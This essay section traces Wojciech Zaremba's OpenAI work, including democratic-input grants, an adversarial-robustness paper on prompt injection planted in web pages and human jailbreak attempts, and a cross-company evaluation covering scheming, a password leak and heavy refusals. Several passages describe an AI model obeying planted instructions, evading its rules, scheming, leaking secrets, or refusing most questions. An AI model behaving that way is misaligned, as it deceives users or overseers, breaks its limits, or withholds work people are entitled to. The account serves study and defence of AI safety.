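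This approach relies on people noticing the faults, and the Codex paper describes faults that they may not notice. Codex sometimes wrote programs that looked right but did something else, and beginners were the least likely to catch them. Chen and colleagues add that people may check less carefully as models improve. They also imagine a highly capable model, trained on users' approval, that writes harmful code that looks good even on careful inspection. Users would praise such a model after its release, and the fault would remain. The researchers found the effect of buggy prompts by experiment, without needing complaints from the public.

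OpenAI has since answered this kind of objection. In *Our principles*, it argues that society and technology develop together and that this takes time, but adds that gradual release is not its only safety strategy. It also promises technical work on alignment and expects periods when it must solve serious problems with governments and other developers before going further. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks OpenAI relies on users alone, because laboratory tests can look for what users miss. It is less reassuring about who decides when a problem is serious enough to stop, since a company that earns money from its models has a reason to keep releasing them.

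Zaremba told Fridman that a small number of people should not control AGI, but that he found politics hard to reason about and trusted Altman's judgement on how to distribute power.

### Democratic inputs to AI

A computer can check a program by running it. Zaremba told Fridman that ordinary language has no such check, so a person may have to judge whether an answer makes sense. On contested subjects, the choice of person matters a great deal.

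In early May 2023, Zaremba and six colleagues met Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, a nonprofit whose software helps large groups find points of agreement. Perrigo (2024) writes in *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* that Zaremba wanted Megill's help. On 25 May, OpenAI announced a grant programme in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023). The announcement lists Zaremba first among its seven authors, but it states the company's position and does not separate his views from those of the others.

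OpenAI's programme asked how a democratic process could decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. Applicants could choose from a list of test questions, such as whether an assistant should give medical advice or emotional support, and how varied the people should be when someone asks for a picture of "a CEO". OpenAI cared more about finding good methods than about the answers. It defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and reaches a decision transparently.

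OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each. Every team had to build a prototype, try it on at least 500 people, publish a report by 20 October, and make its code freely available. Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries competed for the grants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

One of the winning teams, Collective Dialogues, wanted to find policies that people with opposing politics could accept. Participants deliberated on how an AI assistant should handle a sensitive subject. AI helped turn their views into draft clauses, experts selected among the drafts, and people voted on the resulting policy. With American participants, every set of guidelines received more than 72% support across Democrats, Republicans and independents, even the set on vaccine information. A clause calling for regular updates to the policy averaged 85% support across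 participant groups. Taking part also made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI.

The result is encouraging for the method because vaccines divide Americans sharply. But the votes only measured support for a written policy, not whether a model could follow it or whether the voters would like the resulting answers.

OpenAI itself reported several shortcomings:

- Opinions often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, so a single consultation may go out of date quickly.
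- People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI than others, and most teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access.
- Speech recognition software worked badly in several Filipino languages, which made it hard for one team to transcribe its discussions.
- Every Collective Dialogues session included a few people who firmly opposed any restriction on what an assistant may answer, and majority voting overruled them.

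Critics were more concerned with what OpenAI would do with the results. OpenAI said in its 2023 announcement that the experiments were not meant to bind the company, "at least for now", and Perrigo asks what will happen if the public's wishes conflict with investors' incentives. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Collective Alignment team aims to make AI more democratic* notes that democratic influence had so far been limited, and that OpenAI's policies largely shaped ChatGPT's behaviour.

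OpenAI had anticipated part of this criticism. In its announcement, it listed "participation washing", a consultation held for show, as one of the things that can undermine a democratic process, and said that the programme should complement government regulation, not replace it. It was reasonable for the company not to bind itself to untested methods, but that excuse becomes weaker once the methods have been tested.

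### From the grants to the Model Spec

In January 2024, OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team to incorporate public input into its models. Malay Mail (2024) reported that the team would work closely with the Human Data team, which builds the systems for collecting people's input on the models. Zaremba had led human data for GPT-4, but his colleagues Tyna Eloundou and Teddy Lee wrote the announcement, and he appears only in its acknowledgements.

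The team made its first full attempt the following year. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries gave their views on matters covered by the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, and explained their choices. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and OpenAI compared the two rankings.

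People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals and deferred or rejected others.

The 80% figure probably overstates public support for the Model Spec. The model that applied it was trained on human preference data, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the text. OpenAI acknowledges this influence, and also that all the participants had to read English, that they did not weigh one principle against another, and that nobody later asked them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

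This exercise went further than the grants because public views led to changes in a document that OpenAI uses to train its models. Staff still chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to accept, so the public had influence but no binding vote. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a product of iterative deployment that can be revised as the company learns from use, and says that OpenAI continues to invest in collective alignment. The 2025 study does not list Zaremba among its contributors or in its acknowledgements.

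## Safety research and the OpenAI Foundation, 2025 to 2026

Zaremba's last years of work inside OpenAI are less publicly documented than his robotics research. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, credits him with starting both the team that guides the personality of OpenAI's models and the work that became its reasoning models, such as o1. OpenAI's credits list him among the leaders of o1's reasoning research, which partly supports the second claim, but they do not show who started that work. The claim about the personality team has no comparable support.

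In January 2025, Zaremba was the first of eleven authors, three of whom contributed equally, on a safety paper that linked reasoning models to a problem he had worked on as a student.

### Whether reasoning makes a model harder to fool

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues returned to adversarial examples, the deceptive inputs that Zaremba had helped to name in 2013. The problem was still unsolved. The paper quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini as saying that the field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years "and got nowhere". The problem had also become more urgent, because language models now read web pages and messages from strangers and can act on what they read.

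The best defence so far is adversarial training, which lowers a network's average loss on the most damaging version of each training example:

minimise the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over t in T of loss(f(t(x)), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, f is the network, and T is a set of alterations that leave the correct answer unchanged. The method's weakness is that developers have to choose T in advance, and attackers can use alterations outside it. Building larger models had not helped much either.

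Zaremba and his co-authors tested whether a model would resist attacks better if it reasoned for longer. They varied how much computing two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, used while answering (inference-time compute). They did not train the models against the attacks or warn the models about them.

The clearest tests each had one indisputably correct answer. In one group, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker won if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42. In another group, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions. On most tests of this kind, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also usually improves a model's ordinary work, which many other defences make worse.

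Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tested each level on the 80 prompts that had worked at the other four.

| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
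| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level of reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts attackers needed, but they still succeeded after about 23. The second row may also exaggerate the benefit, because the prompts tried at the lowest level had all beaten a model that reasoned more, while those tried at the highest level had all beaten one that reasoned less.

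Longer reasoning helped little where the rules were unclear. An automated attacker asking for help with misuse usually needed only a few attempts to find a wording that the model could answer without clearly breaking its policy. In one sample, the model described in general terms how people plagiarise. The automatic grader counted this as help with wrongdoing, but the researchers found nothing illegal in it. They attribute most of these failures to the grader rather than the model. That explanation is plausible for the samples they print, but it discounts the tests that most resemble real misuse.

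Attackers can also induce the model to think less. This made attacks more successful, especially against o1-mini, but developers can watch for unusually short reasoning. At every level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model used the most compute than in the median case, apparently because the model had become stuck in unproductive loops.

Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and its rules to the law. Their experiments suggest that a judge with more time applies a clear law more reliably. The experiments do not show how to write a law without loopholes or ensure that the judge knows it. Zaremba and colleagues also anticipate the charge of "safetywashing", or presenting an increase in ability as an increase in safety. They argue that greater ability alone would not explain the improvement, because models had tended to do worse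 on similar tests as they became more capable.

Other researchers have since narrowed the finding. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, obtained the same benefit with smaller, openly available models. But when attackers could access the intermediate reasoning, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust and when the parts of an attack resemble its training data. If so, reasoning adds to the value of adversarial training but cannot replace it, and it will help least against the unfamiliar attacks that worried Zaremba and his co-authors.

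### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

That summer, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) published its results on 27 August. It had tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. Both companies had relaxed some external safeguards to allow the tests.

The two companies' models differed most in the tests for hallucination, which means stating falsehoods as facts. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. Neither result is clearly better, because a model that declines most questions is of little use, and the Claude models still had low accuracy when they did answer. None of the models could use tools such as web browsing, which would have made the questions easier.

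The exercise is also relevant to the January paper because some of its tests compared models with and without reasoning. OpenAI concluded that reasoning models tended to do best overall. In a test of whether a model could keep a password secret, o3 and both Claude models had perfect scores. But the Claude models did better with reasoning switched off in one set of attempts to get round the safeguards. Opus 4 also did better without reasoning in tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its users did not set. In one published example, Opus 4 spotted a trick while reasoning and decided not to reveal the password, but then repeated the password while explaining its decision.

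Anthropic's tests covered different topics, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation and support for human misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI accepted Anthropic's finding that OpenAI's models could improve in several areas, including cooperation with misuse, and wrote that its newer GPT-5 was better.

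OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions. Each company knew its own models better, and some of OpenAI's test conversations were developed to find weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, so they could miss weaknesses peculiar to Claude. The exercise tested each company's models in ways that the company had not designed. But the two companies chose the tests and published the results themselves, and OpenAI acknowledged that independent bodies, such as the British and American government institutes for AI testing, could help standardise such work.

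### The move to the Foundation

On 24 March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Zaremba would join it as Head of AI Resilience. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI, describes the job in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* as leading work on the "new challenges that inevitably arise from more capable AI".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave his reason in a post on X, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion* (2026). He wrote that it was critical to change how the world thinks about safety to include "a resilience-style approach", and that Zaremba had many ideas for "a new kind of AI safety". Altman thought no company could deal with the new threats alone.

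Zaremba's program draws on two overlapping pledges from the OpenAI Foundation, neither of which is for his program alone. In October 2025, the Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience, without saying how it would divide the money or over how many years it would spend it. In March 2026, it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion within a year. That $1 billion includes the first spending from the $25 billion, and it also has to cover work on jobs and the economy, and community programs.

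Even so, the new annual target is more than a hundred times the $7.6 million that OpenAI's nonprofit granted in 2024, a figure reported by Beaty (2026) in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. The money comes from the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI, a stake that the company valued at $130 billion in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation also oversees safety and security at the company through a committee of its board. Zaremba thus moved to an organisation that is formally in charge of his old employer but whose wealth depends on that employer's success.

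### The argument for resilience

On 1 June 2026, the Foundation published Zaremba's essay *Resilience in the age of AI*, which sets out the thinking behind his program. He calls AI a general purpose technology, economists' term for an invention that changes a whole society. Fire, for example, kept people warm but also burned down their cities. Over time, societies responded with fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes.

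Electricity followed a similar course. After Thomas Edison's power station began supplying Manhattan in 1882, there were fires, electrocutions and public panic, and cities debated giving up electricity. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories and a national electrical code eventually made it safe enough for a child to use a light switch. Zaremba's point is that safety came from many layers of protection built by different institutions, not from a single invention.

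Zaremba says society took millennia to build resilience to fire and decades to build resilience to electricity, but has only years to build resilience to AI. He also says the early OpenAI team believed that making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment. He still considers alignment critical, but now calls it "only one part of the puzzle".

His program starts with four areas:

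- **Biological threats.** AI that speeds up the search for cures could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Zaremba favours defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks.
- **Cybersecurity.** Large companies can pay for AI defences, so he wants to concentrate on important institutions that cannot. This area was not among the first priorities that Taylor listed in March.
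- **Model safety.** He wants independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that developers have deployed them safely, and more research on alignment.
- **Young people.** The first step is independent research on how AI affects their learning, development and relationships, which should then guide safety standards and schools.

The Foundation has a separate program for jobs. At the time of the essay, it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants.

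Part of this argument is hard to dispute. An AI system that does exactly what its user intends doesn't protect against a user who intends harm, and one developer's safeguards don't apply to another developer's model. Some consequences of AI also don't result from faulty behaviour. Zaremba told Heath that people could still lose their jobs even if OpenAI made the safest models in existence.

He went further in the same interview, saying, "There is no way to align fire." He said the same was true of electricity, so people needed to be resilient to the outcomes. The remark is correct about fire but a poor guide to AI, because developers shape a model's behaviour every time they train it, while nobody can change the chemistry of burning. Fire also has no aims and does not try to evade control. In the essay, Zaremba himself warns that models could deceive people and pursue goals beyond their design.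 If the remark were literally true of AI, his program would have no reason to fund alignment research, so the remark is best read as a claim that alignment is not enough.

Electricity is the closer comparison, but much of its safety came from better products and from rules for those who made and installed them. Insulation and circuit breakers are part of the electrical system, and laboratories test products before people plug them in. The equivalent for AI would be outside testing before release and legal duties for developers. Zaremba supports independent evaluation, but when he lists what society will need besides alignment, he names research, infrastructure, industry coordination and new fields of expertise, and leaves out legislation.

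Societies learned to handle fire and electricity through a long series of accidents, most of them local, but an engineered pandemic could spread around the world before anyone could learn from it. Zaremba does not discuss this difference, which weakens the historical comparison but strengthens the practical case for building defences early.

Heath takes the word "resilience" to imply that Zaremba and OpenAI are comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable, as "something to be withstood". The essay partly supports this reading. It discusses how society can keep up with AI, but not whether AI could advance more slowly. It mentions giving up a technology only once, in the passage on electricity, as an example of a fear that people overcame. But people can prepare for a danger without welcoming it. Stronger defences would be useful whether or not governments slowed AI down, and OpenAI could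 not stop its competitors by halting its own work.

Others at OpenAI have since talked about the pace of AI as a choice. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for voluntary slowdowns and for shared safety thresholds that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, summarises Pachocki's view as being that people can steer progress in AI and that alignment is the core research problem. The same month, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to its board. He said at the time that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem". These views don't contradict Zaremba's call for wider defences, but the comparison with fire leaves out the option of slowing down, which senior people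 in his own organisation take seriously.

### The SecureBio grant

In early autumn 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still listed the June essay as the latest news on AI resilience. One grant recipient, SecureBio, which works to prevent biological catastrophes, had already reported in August that the Foundation had given it $17.2 million to detect outbreaks faster.

Conventional monitoring checks for a list of pathogens, so it could miss a newly engineered one. SecureBio instead uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads fragments of whatever genetic material is in a sample, without a preset list of targets. The samples come from wastewater and nasal swabs. Software then flags suspicious sequences, including those with signs of genetic engineering.

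SecureBio believes it has shown that the method works, but not that it works quickly enough. Getting from a sample to a result that officials could act on takes fourteen days, and the grant is meant to reduce this to three within a year. If infections doubled every three days, an outbreak would grow nearly thirteenfold in the eleven days saved.

Most of the improvement should come from better organisation rather than new science. SecureBio plans to transport samples faster, automate their preparation and reorganise its data processing. Its laboratory can already handle more than 80 samples a week but has run well below that because supplies are expensive. The grant will also fund nasal swabbing in three more cities and tests of whether the system misses whole classes of virus or has gaps an attacker could exploit.

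This fits Zaremba's argument well. The system would work whichever company's model an attacker had used, and it would also help against natural outbreaks. But a warning does not stop an outbreak unless someone responds to it, and SecureBio says a system that could protect a whole country would cost significantly more.

The grant grew out of conversations that began in 2025, while Zaremba was still at the company. Some people at SecureBio were sceptical from the start and suggested that OpenAI first avoid building models that could help someone cause a pandemic. The prevailing answer was that other companies were also advancing quickly, so the world would need better defences even if OpenAI stopped. SecureBio's staff have openly discussed three remaining worries.

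The grant raises a concern about independence, because another part of SecureBio tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. An organisation that hopes for more money from the Foundation might soften its criticism of the company. SecureBio replies that the two parts have separate leaders and budgets, that only the detection work can use the money, and that the grant places no limits on what anyone there may publish. In April 2026, while the grant was still undecided, the testing team published serious criticisms of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is some evidence that the separation works. On several tests the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then supplied much the same information in another form. OpenAI had paid for that evaluation, a more direct financial tie than the grant. Still, budget rules cannot rule out a gradual drift towards kinder judgements, and staff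 acknowledge that risk.

Better detection might also tempt AI companies to relax their own safeguards. SecureBio staff think this effect is real but small compared with the legal, reputational and moral pressure on the companies. Their answer is reasonable for now, though it depends on outside pressure remaining strong. The grant also addresses only one of several routes to a biological disaster, and would reduce the harm from an attack without preventing it.

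Staff consider the most serious concern to be that OpenAI could cite the Foundation's gift as proof that it takes the danger seriously, and so escape demands for costlier measures that would reduce the risk more. No condition in a grant agreement can prevent this. Staff respond by asking the public not to accept philanthropy as an excuse and by continuing to press every leading AI company to slow down. They also support regulation, because no company gains by slowing down alone.
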